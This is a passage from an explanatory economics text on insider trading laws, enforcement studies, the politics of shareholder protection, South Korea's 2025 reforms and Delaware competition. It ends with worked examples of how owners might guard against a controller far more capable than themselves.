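James can also profit from his position without Buyer making any deal. Suppose he learns that Buyer is about to lose its largest customer. Buyer's shares trade at $10 and will fall to $8 when the news comes out. If he sells 10 shares first, he avoids a loss of $20, and the investors who buy them bear it instead. Neither Buyer nor the shareholders who did not trade that week lose money from his sale.

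Independent directors and minority shareholders therefore have no contract to reject, and Buyer has no overpayment to recover in a derivative suit. The investors who lost money could try to sue, but on a stock exchange they don't know who sold them the shares.

Insider trading also costs investors who never trade with an insider. Dealers, who stand ready to buy and sell shares, lose money when the other side knows more than they do, so they charge every buyer a little more and pay every seller a little less. Investors who expect these costs demand a higher return for holding shares. Economists call this return the cost of equity, and the higher it is, the less a company gets for new shares. Insiders can also win over a large outside shareholder by sharing inside information, since the shareholder may find it easier to trade on that information than to monitor the controller.

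Henry Manne, an American law professor, argued against a ban in 1966 on the grounds that insiders' trades bring news into share prices sooner. If he is right, a ban could raise the cost of equity by making companies harder to value.

### Bans and prosecutions in 103 countries

For *The World Price of Insider Trading* (2002), Bhattacharya and Daouk wrote to the exchanges and regulators of every country with a stock market. They asked when each country had banned insider trading and when, if ever, it had first prosecuted someone for it.

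| At the end of 1998 | Had a stock market | Had a ban | Had ever prosecuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developed countries | 22 | 22 | 18 |
| Emerging markets | 81 | 65 | 20 |
| All | 103 | 87 | 38 |

Before 1990, only 34 countries had banned insider trading and 9 had prosecuted anyone for it. Decades could pass between a ban and the first prosecution. The United States passed its law in 1934 and first used it against an insider in 1961. Malaysia passed its ban in 1973 and first enforced it in 1996. Mexico banned insider trading in 1975 but had not prosecuted anyone by the end of 1998.

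Bhattacharya and Daouk then compared each country's cost of equity, the return investors demand, before and after the ban, and before and after the first prosecution. They estimated it in several ways because nobody can observe it.

| Measure of the cost of equity | Countries | Change after the first prosecution |
|---|---|---|
| Share returns, adjusted for risk, exchange rates, ease of trading and openness to foreign investors | Up to 55 | 7 points a year lower |
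| Dividend yield plus dividend growth | 38 | 6 points a year lower |
| Bankers' ratings of country risk | 97 | 0.3 points a year lower |

After the ban alone, none of these measures changed clearly once the two economists had allowed for the country's opening to foreign investors.

The range from 0.3 to 7 points is very wide. If a share will pay $1 a year forever, investors who demand a 20% yearly return will pay $5 for it. If they demand 19.7%, they will pay $5.08, and if they demand 13%, they will pay $7.69. It is hard to believe that one court case could raise share prices by half, even in emerging markets, where most of the effect occurred and yearly returns of 18% to 28% were common. Past returns are also an awkward measure, because when investors start to accept a lower return, share prices rise and the measured return goes up for a while. The dividend result disappeared under another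 statistical method, although the 7-point estimate barely changed. Bhattacharya and Daouk warn against putting much weight on the exact figures.

### What a first prosecution measures

Bhattacharya and Daouk were reluctant to say that a country's first insider trading prosecution caused the fall in the cost of equity that followed it. They found that countries' credit ratings also rose after the first prosecution, although an insider trading case has no obvious bearing on whether a country will repay its debts, and they suspected that something else had made these countries more attractive to outside investors. A government that prosecutes its first insider may, for example, be improving its courts and its treatment of investors at the same time. Governments may also prosecute when the cost of equity is unusually high, in which case it might have fallen anyway.

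The date of a country's first prosecution is also a crude measure of enforcement. It treats failed and successful prosecutions alike, and it leaves out settlements, fines and every later case. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand had bans but no prosecutions by the end of 1998, so the measure groups them with Nigeria and Pakistan. A regulator that deterred all insider trading would also have no one to prosecute, and the measure would count its ban as unenforced. Using regulators' budgets instead avoids this problem, but a regulator with a large staff may still do little to enforce the law.

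European countries adopted the EU's directive against market abuse, which covers insider trading, at different times, and this allows a better test. Christensen and colleagues estimate that the directive made shares about 10% easier to trade, by a measure that combines several trading costs. Better supervision had an effect even before the first enforcement action, so investors seem to respond to a credible threat of enforcement as well as to actual cases. Trading did not become easier in countries where earlier regulation had been weak and the directive was also weakly implemented.

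*Insider Trading Laws and Stock Markets Around the World* suggests a larger role for the law itself. It found that countries with stricter insider trading laws generally had less concentrated ownership, more accurate share prices and more active trading. But countries with strict laws may also be the ones that enforce them, so enforcement may explain some of these differences.

### When an unenforced ban is worse than none

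Bhattacharya and Daouk (2009), in *When No Law is Better Than a Good Law*, argue that a ban without prosecutions can leave a country worse off than no ban, rather than simply having no effect, if two conditions hold.

One is that the ban addresses a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person gains by doing something whatever the others do, yet all would be better off if nobody did it. The other is that some people obey the law even when nobody enforces it, because of conscience, their social circle or a strong fear of being caught. Those who disobey then face less competition and can do more harm than before.

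Bhattacharya and Daouk compare inside information to guns, which threaten others but protect their owner. If only law-abiding people give up their guns, they are worse off than when everyone was armed. The argument doesn't apply to pollution, because a factory's smoke doesn't protect it from its neighbors' smoke. An unenforced pollution law may be useless, but it leaves those who obey it no more exposed to pollution than before.

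A numerical version of their model shows how this could happen in a stock market. A share is equally likely to turn out to be worth $11 or $9. There is one insider for every four ordinary traders. Each insider has a hunch about the share's value that is right 60% of the time, and can pay a fee to find out for certain. Dealers know all this and set their prices to break even.

| Rule | Insiders among those who trade | Accuracy of their information | Price a seller gets |
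|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 20% | 60% | $9.96 |
| Unenforced ban, half of insiders disobey | 11% | 100% | $9.89 |
| Unenforced ban, a tenth disobey | 2% | 100% | $9.98 |
| Enforced ban | 0% | | $10.00 |

Companies sell new shares at the price in the last column. With no ban, a dealer who receives an order to sell knows that there is a 20% chance it comes from an insider, whose hunch lowers the share's expected value by 20 cents, so he takes 4 cents off the price. Under an unenforced ban he meets fewer insiders, but those he meets know the truth. In general, the unenforced ban is worse than none if

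f × g / (1 + f × g) > (2q − 1) × g / (1 + g)

where g is the number of insiders per ordinary trader, f is the fraction of them who ignore the ban, and q is how often a hunch is right. With g at 0.25 and q at 0.6, the ban does harm if more than one insider in six ignores it.

The model is convincing only if the remaining insiders really do trade more when others obey the law, because the extra trading is their reason to pay for better information. In the example, certainty is worth 80 cents for each share an insider trades. Bhattacharya and Daouk assume that he trades one share when there is no ban and two when some of his rivals have dropped out. If the research costs $1.20, it is worth buying only if he trades two. If he traded one share in both cases, the ban would give him no added reason to buy the research, and the ban could only help.

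The two economists tested the idea on the same countries as before, but this time allowed for the fact that the cost of equity, corruption and the quality of government might influence whether a country passes or enforces a ban. The cost of equity rose after an unenforced ban in emerging markets, with no clear change in developed countries. It fell in both groups when a prosecution followed.

The estimate is large enough to doubt. Taken literally, it implies that an unenforced ban raises the cost of equity in an emerging market by about 32 percentage points a year once investors no longer expect enforcement. That is more than many of these markets returned annually. Simpler methods gave increases of about 12 and 25 points, so the direction of the effect is more consistent than its size.

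Bhattacharya and Daouk also looked for harm from unenforced bans in countries where more insiders were likely to ignore the law. They found it in countries with more corruption and in those with tighter controls on foreign capital, but not when they identified such countries by the share of foreign investors, the protection of minority shareholders or a survey measure of trust. Shares became harder to trade after an unenforced ban, but this also happened in developed countries, where the theory predicts less harm. In the European study, weak regulation brought no clear benefit, which is a milder failure than causing harm.

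The evidence is therefore strong enough to justify warning a government against passing a ban it does not intend to enforce, but it does not show that most such bans have done damage. The argument also does not apply easily to James's truck deal. A controller who declines to overcharge his own company does not make himself vulnerable to overcharging by others, so an unenforced rule against such deals is more likely to be useless than harmful.

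### Do prices become more accurate?

Manne objected that a ban would keep news out of share prices. Fernandes and Ferreira (2007), in *Insider Trading Laws and Stock Price Informativeness*, tested this with data from 48 countries between 1980 and 2003. They measured how much of the movement in a company's share price was not explained by the local and American markets. This fraction should be higher when investors trade on news about individual companies.

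In the 15 developed countries where the three years before the first prosecution could be compared with the three years after, the average rose from 0.59 to 0.65, and only Japan's figure fell. In 10 emerging markets the average fell from 0.52 to 0.41, but in the larger comparisons the change in emerging markets was generally not significant.

Fernandes and Ferreira attribute the difference to who replaces insiders as a source of information. Where courts and company accounts are reliable, outsiders start to research companies once they no longer have to compete with better-informed insiders. In emerging markets, insiders had supplied much of the information in prices, and nobody fully took their place. An earlier study of Mexico found that insiders' trades had moved share prices before companies released their news. More analysts begin to follow companies in emerging markets after a first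 prosecution, but analysts there tend to supply news about the whole market rather than about individual companies.

Manne may therefore have been partly right about countries with weak institutions. Enforcement can still lower the cost of equity there, because outsiders care about who has the information as well as how much of it is in the price. If enforcement makes some private information public, outsiders run less risk of trading with someone who knows more.

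The measure is open to dispute because rumors and pricing errors also move individual shares. Fernandes and Ferreira got similar results when they tested how well prices predicted future earnings. Many countries first prosecuted insider trading just before the 1997 Asian crisis, when shares fell together, but leaving out the crisis years did not change the pattern.

### How hard countries punish insiders

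Countries that have prosecuted insider trading can still punish offenders very differently. Bromberg, Gilligan and Ramsay, in *The extent and intensity of insider trading enforcement*, collected about 1,400 sanctions against nearly 700 people and companies in six places between 2009 and 2015. They scored each offender's punishment, giving the most points for prison and fewer for management bans or fines. According to their summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the median score was 18.2 in Australia, 17.35 in Hong Kong and only 4.6 in Singapore. Yet Singapore brought its first prosecution in 1978, 18 years before Australia, so the date of the first case would make Singapore look like the more established enforcer.

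Typical punishments in the United States were also fairly light, though some were very heavy, according to Pursuit's *How insider traders dodge jail on geography*. Rankings of enforcement also depend on what researchers adjust for. After adjusting for trading volume, Anand, Choi and colleagues (2019) found in *An empirical comparison of insider trading enforcement* that Canada enforced its ban more intensely than the United States.

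### The trades that remain

Even the profits of convicted insiders can be a misleading measure of how well the law works. *Illegal insider trading profitability and the legal environment* (Batten, Liu and Sha, 2026) studied 521 Chinese cases from 2006 to 2018 and found that insiders made more per trade in provinces with stronger legal institutions. A one-standard-deviation improvement in those institutions was associated with returns 2.8 to 5.8 percentage points higher.

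This could mean that enforcement is working, because it deters the least profitable trades. Suppose insiders have three chances to trade, worth $15, $30 and $60. If the expected penalty for each trade is $10, they take all three and make $35 on average before penalties. If the penalty is $20, they skip the smallest trade, so the average gain rises to $45 while the total falls from $105 to $90. Batten and colleagues favor this explanation. But their data cover only the trades that the authorities caught, and stronger provinces may be better at catching the most profitable ones. The researchers corrected for this as far as they could. All 521 cases involved buying before good news, so they don't show how insiders behave when, like James, they sell before bad news.

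American evidence fits the same explanation. Kacperczyk and Pagnotta's *Legal Risk and Insider Trading* (2023) examines 530 SEC investigations around two events that changed the penalties insiders could expect. When legal risk was higher, insiders traded less aggressively and limited themselves to more valuable tips. This suggests that enforcement makes the remaining insiders more cautious, whereas in Bhattacharya and Daouk's model an unenforced ban makes them bolder.

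In China, fines often only equal the illegal profit. Even if insiders must also give back that profit, such a fine deters them only if they think they are more likely than not to be caught.

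## Why some countries adopt strong protections and others weaken them

China could raise its fines for insider trading, and Delaware could bring back the double approval it dropped in 2025. Whether a government makes such changes depends on who gains from the rules and who can change them. Controllers like James lose from strict rules, and they are often rich and well connected. Many countries have strict rules anyway. Some scholars attribute this to the legal tradition each country inherited, often centuries ago, while others attribute it to the politics of the past hundred years.

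### How common law might protect investors

In 1998 La Porta and his co-authors reported that common law countries protected shareholders better than civil law countries, but they did not explain why. In *The Economic Consequences of Legal Origins*, La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer (2008) proposed that the difference arose because common law developed to settle disputes between private parties, while French civil law developed to carry out state policy.

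The difference may go back to the twelfth century, when England began to rely on local juries. France was more violent, and its nobles could bully a local court, so the king sent his own judges. Later revolutions widened the gap. English judges sided with property owners against the Crown and won appointments for life in 1701. Many French judges had bought their posts from the king and were on the losing side of the Revolution. Napoleon then tried to limit judges to applying a written code. Conquest and colonization spread both systems. Of the 150 countries in the three economists' largest sample, 42 have common law and 84 have French civil law.

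This history could affect James because an independent judge is more likely to protect Buyer's other owners against a powerful man. If James followed every step the law lists for approving the truck purchase, a judge who can apply a broad principle, such as a director's duty of loyalty, can still condemn the deal, but a judge who may only apply the list has to let it stand. La Porta and colleagues cite research by Enriques on Italian judges, who let insiders take investors' money as long as the company had followed the correct procedure. Common law judges can also extend an old ruling to a new form of self-dealing, whereas a gap in a strict code remains until parliament acts.

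Much of the protection in common law countries, though, comes from statutes and regulators rather than judges. La Porta and colleagues answer that these statutes build on what judges had already done, and that common law countries regulate to support markets, while civil law countries regulate to replace them. This may be true, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because almost any rule that works in a common law country can be described as supporting the market.

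The theory makes two testable predictions. Legal families should differ even in dictatorships, where voters have no say, and the differences should last. The evidence supports both fairly well. Among 37 autocracies, those with French civil law scored 0.34 lower on the anti-self-dealing index than those with common law, about the same gap as in the full sample. A separate study of 40 countries found that court procedures were more formal under civil law in 1950 and still were in 2000, with no sign of convergence.

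Legal origin may still be a proxy for something else, such as culture. Licht, Goldschmidt and Schwartz (2005), in *Culture, Law, and Corporate Governance*, found stronger shareholder voting rights in countries whose culture favors self-assertion and tolerates uncertainty. They reason that people there are more willing to settle conflicts in court. They also think British rule may have shaped these attitudes, which makes culture and legal origin hard to separate.

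### Stock markets that shrank and grew back

Rajan and Zingales made the best-known case against legal origin as an explanation in *The Great Reversals* (2003). Their figures go back to 1913, when the average stock market was worth 66% of annual output in ten French civil law countries and 53% in five common law countries. By 1999 the common law average was 130% and the French civil law average was 74%. Countries' legal families had hardly changed, so legal origin could not explain why the order reversed.

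| Stock market value relative to GDP | 1913 | 1950 | 1980 | 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 109% | 77% | 38% | 225% |
| United States | 39% | 33% | 46% | 152% |
| France | 78% | 8% | 9% | 117% |
| Germany | 44% | 15% | 9% | 67% |
| Japan | 49% | 5% | 33% | 95% |
| Sweden | 47% | 18% | 11% | 177% |

La Porta and colleagues checked the sources for the 1913 figures and found errors. Cuba had the largest market in the data, at 219% of output, but most of that was bonds. Shares came to 33%, and the largest company in that total was an electric utility incorporated in New Jersey. They put Egypt at no more than 40% instead of 109%, and cite other estimates of 54% for France and 95% for the United States. With all four changes, the averages are about 38% for the French civil law countries and 64% for the common law ones. They admit that they picked Cuba and Egypt because the figures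 looked bizarre, and that a full check would lower some common law figures too. The evidence for a reversal is therefore weak.

The evidence for a collapse is much better. Even if the French market was worth only 54% of output in 1913, it had lost most of that by 1950. La Porta and colleagues argue that legal tradition shaped how governments responded to depression and war. Civil law governments replaced markets with state banks and state investment, while the United States answered the Depression with securities regulation and deposit insurance. Their explanation fits the decline. But the French and Swedish markets grew more than tenfold relative to output between 1980 and 1999 under the same legal traditions, so the recovery must be due to something that changed.

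Rajan and Zingales trace weak investor protection to the interests of large, established companies, which can pay for investments out of profits while new rivals need outside money. Weak investor protection benefits established companies by limiting funding for domestic rivals, just as tariffs benefit them by keeping out foreign ones. If they are right, investor protection should improve when a country opens to trade, since foreign competition leaves established companies less to defend. *Shareholder Protection, Stock Market Development, and Politics* (Pagano and Volpin, 2005) cites supporting research by Braun and Raddatz, which found that the relative strength of those for and against freer trade predicted later financial development well.

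### War and the politics of labor

Roe (2006), in *Legal Origins, Politics, and Modern Stock Markets*, offers another reason for the collapse. Nearly every core civil law nation was invaded and occupied in the twentieth century, while no core common law nation was. After 1945 the damaged countries were busy rebuilding, fighting communism at home and managing conflict between left and right, and small investors mattered little to these goals. Roe thinks a government that wants a stock market can protect investors under either legal tradition, but one that doesn't want a stock market won't use the legal means it has, even if they are good.

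According to related theories, organized workers allied with the families that owned companies. The families kept shareholder rights weak and held on to the benefits of control, and the workers got secure jobs. La Porta and colleagues doubt that unions would support tunneling, because money that insiders divert from the company can no longer go into wages or taxes.

Roe's evidence on wartime damage comes from 24 mostly rich countries. Those whose economies did worst between 1913 and 1945 later had more concentrated ownership. When La Porta and colleagues used a different measure of ownership and 34 countries, the link disappeared. Roe's theory concerns rich countries, so adding poor ones is not quite a fair test. But even in the original 24, wartime growth did not predict larger stock markets or lower block premiums. Sweden stayed out of both world wars, yet its stock market shrank from 47%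 of output to 11%. Decades of social democratic government would explain that decline better than wartime destruction.

Legal tradition seems to matter for self-dealing law, but so does labor politics, somewhat more than the three economists suggest. They report that political variables seldom mattered once they had allowed for legal origin. That is true across the dozen or so kinds of law they tested, but two of the three political variables did matter for the anti-self-dealing index. A country that the left or center had governed throughout 1928 to 1995 scored about 0.15 lower than one they had never governed, and countries with stronger unions also scored lower. French legal origin had a larger effect, at about 0.34. Klein's *Political Instability and Financial Development* (2007) quotes later work by Roe and Jordan Siegel in which political stability predicted financial development even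 after they allowed for legal origin.

### More shareholders, more votes for protection

Pagano and Volpin explain how two similar countries could end up with opposite laws. Their model has founders, workers and "rentiers", who live off their investments. After the founders sell shares, everyone votes on how well the law protects shareholders. Founders always vote for weak protection and rentiers for strong protection, so the workers decide the outcome.

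Workers benefit from some of what a founder diverts, for example when he hires too many people or pays generously to avoid conflict, but those who own shares also lose dividends. In the model, they vote for strong protection when their stake in the company is larger than the fraction of diverted profit that reaches them.

Suppose a founder has $200 and wants to buy machines that cost $10 and earn $16 each. He sells half the shares to raise money. Strong law secures 75% of the earnings for dividends, and weak law secures 25%. He diverts the rest, and workers get a benefit worth 10 cents from each diverted dollar. Under strong law, each machine pays $12 in dividends, so investors will pay $6 for their half and he must provide the other $4. Under weak law, each machine pays $4 in dividends, so investors will pay $2 and he must provide $8. Rentiers have $180 to invest, and workers buy whatever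 shares are left.

| | Investors expect weak law | Investors expect strong law |
|---|---|---|
| Machines the founder can buy | 25 | 50 |
| Money from outside investors | $50 | $300 |
| Part that workers supply | $0 | $120 |
| Workers' stake in the company | 0% | 20% |
| How workers vote | Weak law | Strong law |

Strong and weak legal protections can each sustain themselves. When people expect weak law, founders sell few shares, and workers, who own none, vote for weak law. When people expect strong law, workers own 20% of a larger company. They gain 20 cents and lose 10 cents for every dollar paid out as dividends instead of being diverted, so they vote for strong law. A country can stay in either state for decades until a large enough change, such as a jump in the profitability of new investment, moves it to the other.

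Only this account predicts that a growing number of shareholders will itself lead to stronger law. Pagano and Volpin tested it on 47 countries from 1993 to 2002, using the anti-director rights index, which they updated every year with questionnaires. In each year up to 1997, one more point on the index was associated with a stock market that was larger by 17 to 20 percentage points of GDP. After 1997 the association was weaker and no longer statistically significant. It almost vanished when they compared each country with its own past. When they also accounted for the previous year's market size and the market's influence on the law, the association returned at 10 percentage points of GDP, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 19.

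This support is modest because the scores come from an index that Spamann found full of errors, and the test has no data on how many workers owned shares or how they voted. The test therefore checks whether law and markets move together, which other theories also predict, but not whether voting connects them as the theory claims. Later research on 28 countries comes closer to testing that connection. It found only weak signs that stronger shareholder law led to larger markets, but better evidence that larger markets led to stronger law.

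Voting systems may also matter. In *The Political Economy of Corporate Governance*, Pagano and Volpin (2005) compared 45 countries and found weaker shareholder protection in those with more proportional elections. They expect such elections to favor a deal between owners and workers. But La Porta and colleagues found no clear link between proportional elections and the anti-self-dealing index across 39 democracies, although they did find weaker prospectus disclosure in countries with more proportional elections.

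### Civil law countries catch up

Legal tradition does not seem to fix a country's level of protection. In *Shareholder Protection and Stock Market Development*, Armour, Deakin and colleagues (2008) tracked the law from the mid-1990s and found that common law countries began with stronger protection but civil law countries were catching up. They suggest that common law countries merely had a head start, because the emerging world standard drew mainly on British and American practice. Pagano and Volpin also found that average protection rose by 13.6% between 1993 and 2002, and that countries with weak rules improved most.

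Statutes seem easier to change than courts. A civil law parliament can copy a disclosure rule or a shareholder vote requirement in one session, but its courts may remain just as formal for fifty years. Legal origin may therefore be a better predictor of whether judges will catch a disguised deal than of which rules a country can adopt.

Pagano and Volpin think cross-border mergers help countries with weak protections catch up. A company can escape weak law at home by merging with one from a stricter country. Its owners and workers then have nothing left to gain from the weak law, so opposition to reform shrinks. Countries where foreigners bought more companies did strengthen their law more, especially if they had started with weak protections. But foreign buyers may also prefer countries that are about to reform, which would produce the same pattern.

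### South Korea since 2025

South Korea, a civil law country in the German legal family, has gone further than most countries in strengthening protections. Founding families control its largest business groups, often with small stakes, and investors have long paid less for Korean shares than for similar shares elsewhere. About 14 million Koreans, more than a quarter of the population, own shares. Their anger over mergers and spin-offs that favored controlling families became an election issue.

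In March 2025 South Korea's Democratic Party, which held a majority in parliament but not the presidency, passed a bill to make directors answerable to shareholders as well as to the company. The acting president vetoed it. The party's candidate, Lee Jae-myung, won the presidency in June after promising to more than double the main share index to 5,000 points. Parliament passed a similar law in July, this time with conservative support.

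The new duty closes a gap. When the controller in the earlier example had the company issue him underpriced shares, the company gained $100 while the minority shareholders lost $180. Directors who owed loyalty only to the company could therefore say they had not harmed it.

A second law, passed in August 2025, makes cumulative voting compulsory at listed companies with assets of at least 2 trillion won. Korea had introduced cumulative voting in 1998, after the Asian financial crisis, but let companies exclude it in their charters, and most did. The August law also requires shareholders to elect at least two members of the audit committee separately from the other directors, with the controller's votes capped at 3% of the shares. Business associations warned that foreign funds would win board seats, and the conservatives boycotted the parliamentary vote.

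Korea's main share index rose by about 75% in 2025. This is weak evidence about the reforms' effects, because demand for memory chips lifted Samsung and SK Hynix, which make up a large part of the index. The rule on cumulative voting took effect only in September 2026, and most Korean companies elect directors in March, so its first broad test will come in 2027. A better measure would be whether companies with powerful controlling families gained more than others, or whether sales of new shares at low prices and one-sided mergers became rarer.

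A left-wing party pushed for shareholder rights, and parliament strengthened union rights the day before it voted on cumulative voting. Workers and small shareholders both wanted to limit the controlling families, whereas theories about labor place the two groups on opposite sides. The order of events fits Pagano and Volpin's model better, since millions of people bought shares first and politicians then competed for their votes.

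### Competition among American states

American companies can choose which state's law governs them, regardless of where they do business. Delaware earns a large part of its budget from companies that choose it, so it has a strong reason to please whoever makes the choice. In 1974 the law professor William Cary called this a race to the bottom, in which states compete by favoring managers. Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that investors pay less for shares in companies governed by bad law, so founders have reason to choose good law.

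Before he sells shares, the founder with the machines prefers strong law because he will end up with $500, made up of $300 in dividends and $200 that he diverts, compared with $350 under weak law. Once investors have paid for 50 machines, he would make $700 instead of $500 if the law became weak, and the other shareholders would have $100 instead of $300. Winter's argument therefore works best for companies that are about to sell shares, and Cary's for those that already have.

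A controlling shareholder who wants to move a company to a state with laxer rules needs a shareholder vote, but can often win it alone. The threat of leaving can be enough to make a state weaken its protections. After Tesla moved to Texas and other companies considered leaving, Delaware loosened its rules on controlling shareholders, and share prices fell most at companies where the largest shareholder held the largest share of the votes. Competition between states had not always worked against shareholders. A 2001 study by Robert Daines found signs that Delaware law made companies more valuable.

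Competition also affects how often lawmakers revise corporate law. West (2001), in *The Puzzling Divergence of Corporate Law*, compared Japan's company law with the model statute that many American states follow, both of which were based on a 1933 Illinois law. Using nearly 30,000 observations from 1950 to 2000, West found that the two had diverged. American states kept revising their law under pressure from interest groups and rival states. Japan, which had one national law and gave lawyers little role in drafting it, mostly revised its law in response to scandals or foreign pressure. Its cut in the filing fee for derivative suits, which followed the collapse of its bubble economy, fits this pattern.

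### When insiders turn against the rules

A founder who has sold his shares has $200 to gain from weaker law, so a protection that depends on his goodwill will not last. But each new company of the same size would bring him $150 less under weak law. If he expects to raise money for two more, he would lose $300 and so would rather keep the strong law. Protection should therefore be safer in a country where many companies still need outside investors than in one where established controllers can rely on their profits.

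A protection is also less likely to be weakened when the people it protects can vote and know what they would lose. In the example, weakening the law after the sale would cost the workers $80 in dividends and bring them only $40 in other benefits. Millions of such voters support Korea's directors' duty, which passed with the backing of both main parties. The same voters support cumulative voting, but only one party does, so it is more at risk if the government changes.

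Large numbers of shareholders help less if a controller can escape the rule without their approval. Korean companies did this after 1998 by amending their charters, and American controllers can do it by reincorporating the company in another state. Making a rule compulsory prevents companies from opting out through their charters. Requiring approval from a majority of the minority shareholders would stop controllers from reincorporating without their consent, but a state that hopes to attract controllers has little reason to require it.

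A government that controls companies can gain from weakening minority shareholders' rights, because it can then sell its controlling stakes for more. Brazil weakened these rights in 1997 while it was selling controlling stakes in state companies. La Porta and colleagues cite research by Tatiana Nenova, who found that the value of control at Brazilian companies more than doubled in the second half of that year. It fell back to its earlier level when the government restored some of the rights at the start of 1999, after selling its largest telephone companies.

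## Which protections still work when the controller is far more capable than the owners

A rule that survives every attempt to repeal it can still fail if the controller outwits the people who rely on it. James already knows more about the trucks than Buyer's other owners do, but they can ask a dealer what a truck is worth and a lawyer what the contract means. Suppose he were so much more capable than they are that they could not follow his reasoning even with all the documents, and he could draft a hundred deals in the time they took to read one.

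No study has tested legal protections against a controller far more capable than the owners. The controllers in Israel, India and Hong Kong faced investors and judges of roughly their own ability. Any answer is therefore an inference from how each protection works. It also assumes that courts and regulators, even if less skilled than the controller, remain independent of him, since no rule would restrain a controller who could control the judges too.

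### What the owners have to do

| Task for the owners, or a judge acting for them | Protections | How a more capable controller gets around them |
|---|---|---|
| Judge whether a deal is fair | Shareholder votes, approval by independent directors, fairness review | He offers bad deals that look good |
| Find a wrong and prove it | Derivative suits, fraud rules, insider trading bans | He leaves no evidence, or misleading evidence |
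| Notice a simple event | Equal treatment, pre-emptive rights, flat bans, a burden of proof on the controller | He takes value in a way the rule does not cover |

Disclosure supports all of these protections, but it helps most when the owners only have to notice that something happened. If loans to James are banned, a one-line report that Buyer has lent him money is enough to reveal the breach, but a hundred pages on the price of the trucks may not help owners who cannot tell a sound valuation from a cleverly misleading one.

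### Voting on deals that owners cannot judge

Suppose a fraction s of the deals James proposes would each cost the minority $40, and the rest would each bring it $10. The owners recognize a fraction d of the bad deals, vote those down and approve everything else. On average, each proposal brings the minority

(1 − s) × $10 − s × (1 − d) × $40

If half the proposals are bad, the results are as follows.

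| Bad deals that owners recognize | Average result per proposal |
|---|---|
| 90% | +$3 |
| 75% | $0 |
| 50% | −$5 |
| None | −$15 |

If the owners recognize fewer than 75% of the bad deals, they would do better to refuse every deal. James can also respond to their weakness by proposing more bad deals. If four in five deals are bad, the owners have to recognize about 94% of the bad ones to break even.

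Owners who are nearly always right can still lose to a controller who can predict their mistakes. Suppose they would wrongly approve one bad deal in a hundred. If the controller drafts 300 bad deals, there is a 95% chance that the owners would approve at least one, and he can propose only a deal he knows they would approve. A test in which the owners caught 99% of a random sample of bad deals would therefore greatly overstate their protection against him.

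A vote still has one advantage, because owners need no skill to refuse a deal. Owners who know they are outmatched can reject every proposal. But a persuasive circular may convince them that they understand a deal that is far harder to judge than the salaries Israeli shareholders voted on.

Owners have to do much less under fairness review, because James must prove that the deal was fair, but the judge still faces the hard question of whether it was. Suppose the judge initially thinks a deal is equally likely to be fair or unfair, and 95% of fair deals come with convincing evidence of fairness. If only 5% of unfair deals come with such evidence, a judge who sees it should be 95% sure that the deal was fair. If James can produce equally convincing evidence for 80% of unfair deals, the judge should be only 54% sure.

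That is still enough for a court that asks only whether the deal is more likely fair than not. A stricter standard of proof would protect the owners better, but James could rarely meet it even for a fair deal, so the burden would work almost like a ban. If the judge did not realize how good James was at producing evidence, the burden would hardly restrain him.

### Penalties larger than the controller's wealth

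In the earlier calculation, outsiders noticed half of James's deals and had a one-in-ten chance of catching him. If he hides his deals so well that they notice only one in twenty, the chance falls to one in a hundred. To deter him from taking $30, the penalty must then exceed

$30 × 0.99 / 0.01 = $2,970

| Chance of catching James | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | $270 |
| 1% | $2,970 |
| 0.1% | $29,970 |

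If Buyer is worth $1,000, James's 60% stake is worth $600. A penalty can't take more than he has, so if his total wealth is W, fines can deter him only when

p > G / (G + W)

If a controller would gain $30 by getting away with self-dealing and lose $600 if caught, the chance of being caught must be above 4.8% to make self-dealing a losing bet. Prison can still punish a person who has no money to lose, but sentences also have a maximum, and a controller that is a company cannot go to prison.

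Such large penalties also deter honest deals, even if judges rarely err. If there were a one-in-a-hundred chance that a court would wrongly unwind a fair deal and impose the $2,970 penalty, James would drop a fair deal that would have earned him $20. He would be as likely to pay the penalty for a fair deal as for an unfair one, so the penalty discourages him from dealing with Buyer at all rather than from cheating it.

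Lawmakers could make a controller post a bond before he deals with his company, and forfeit it if a court finds that he cheated. (In Japan, the suing shareholder may have to post one instead.) A bond prevents him from hiding that money before the judgment, but it cannot exceed his wealth. It is also expensive. If tying up money costs James 2% a year in lost earnings, a $2,970 bond held for five years costs him $297, far more than he could make from an honest deal of this size.

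A single bond covering all the controller's deals would cost less per deal, but he can lose it only once. Suppose he makes 100 bad deals, each with a 1% chance of discovery. On average he keeps $2,970 after returning what the courts recover, and he has a 63% chance of forfeiting the bond, so he still expects to come out $1,087 ahead.

Penalties and bonds work much better when the breach is easy to see. If the owners have a 90% chance of catching James, a penalty above $3.33 is enough to deter him. A very capable controller is therefore a reason to write rules whose breach is obvious, rather than to raise fines for breaches that nobody can find.

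### Simple rules and refusal by default

James gains from an overpayment only because he owns more of Seller than of Buyer. When Buyer pays a dividend of $100, he gets $60 and the other shareholders get $40, and they can check without knowing anything about the business that he received the same amount per share as they did. A law could extend this equal treatment to trades between companies by requiring a controller to hold the same stake in every company that trades with his own. He would then gain nothing from a distorted price, however well he disguised it.

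Pre-emptive rights also require little judgment, because a shareholder who always buys her full portion is protected from dilution even if she can't tell that the new shares are underpriced.

These rules fail when the controller finds a method they don't cover, as seems to have happened in Bulgaria, and a more capable controller would presumably find more such methods. He might turn a forbidden loan into an advance payment for goods, or hide that he owns the supplier. Some methods involve no transaction, so the owners would have no payment, contract or share issue to notice. For example, James could tell Buyer not to open a store in a town where another of his companies does business.

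Lawmakers could instead forbid everything except a short list of permitted dealings, such as equal dividends, pay below a fixed limit, and purchases at a public market price. The controller would have to persuade someone to add to the list, rather than find a gap in the rules. This would not help with the unopened store, because a company has to leave most business decisions to whoever runs it.

Refusal by default also sacrifices good deals. In the earlier example of 100 proposals, 20 would each cost the minority $40 and 80 would each bring it $10. If the owners cannot tell them apart, refusing all of them forgoes $800 from the good deals and accepting all of them loses $800 on the bad ones, so the two policies are equally good.

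Greater ability could change either figure. A brilliant controller might offer deals that bring the minority $30 each, so that refusing them would cost it $2,400. He might also devise deals that take $400 each, so that accepting them would cost it $8,000. Nobody knows which figure would grow faster. But a single bad deal can take everything the owners have invested, while refusing a deal usually leaves them where they were. This favors refusal for very large deals and more freedom for small ones that the company can reverse. The main exception is a company in serious trouble that only its controller will lend to, since refusing his loan could also cost the owners everything.

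### Hiring someone equally capable

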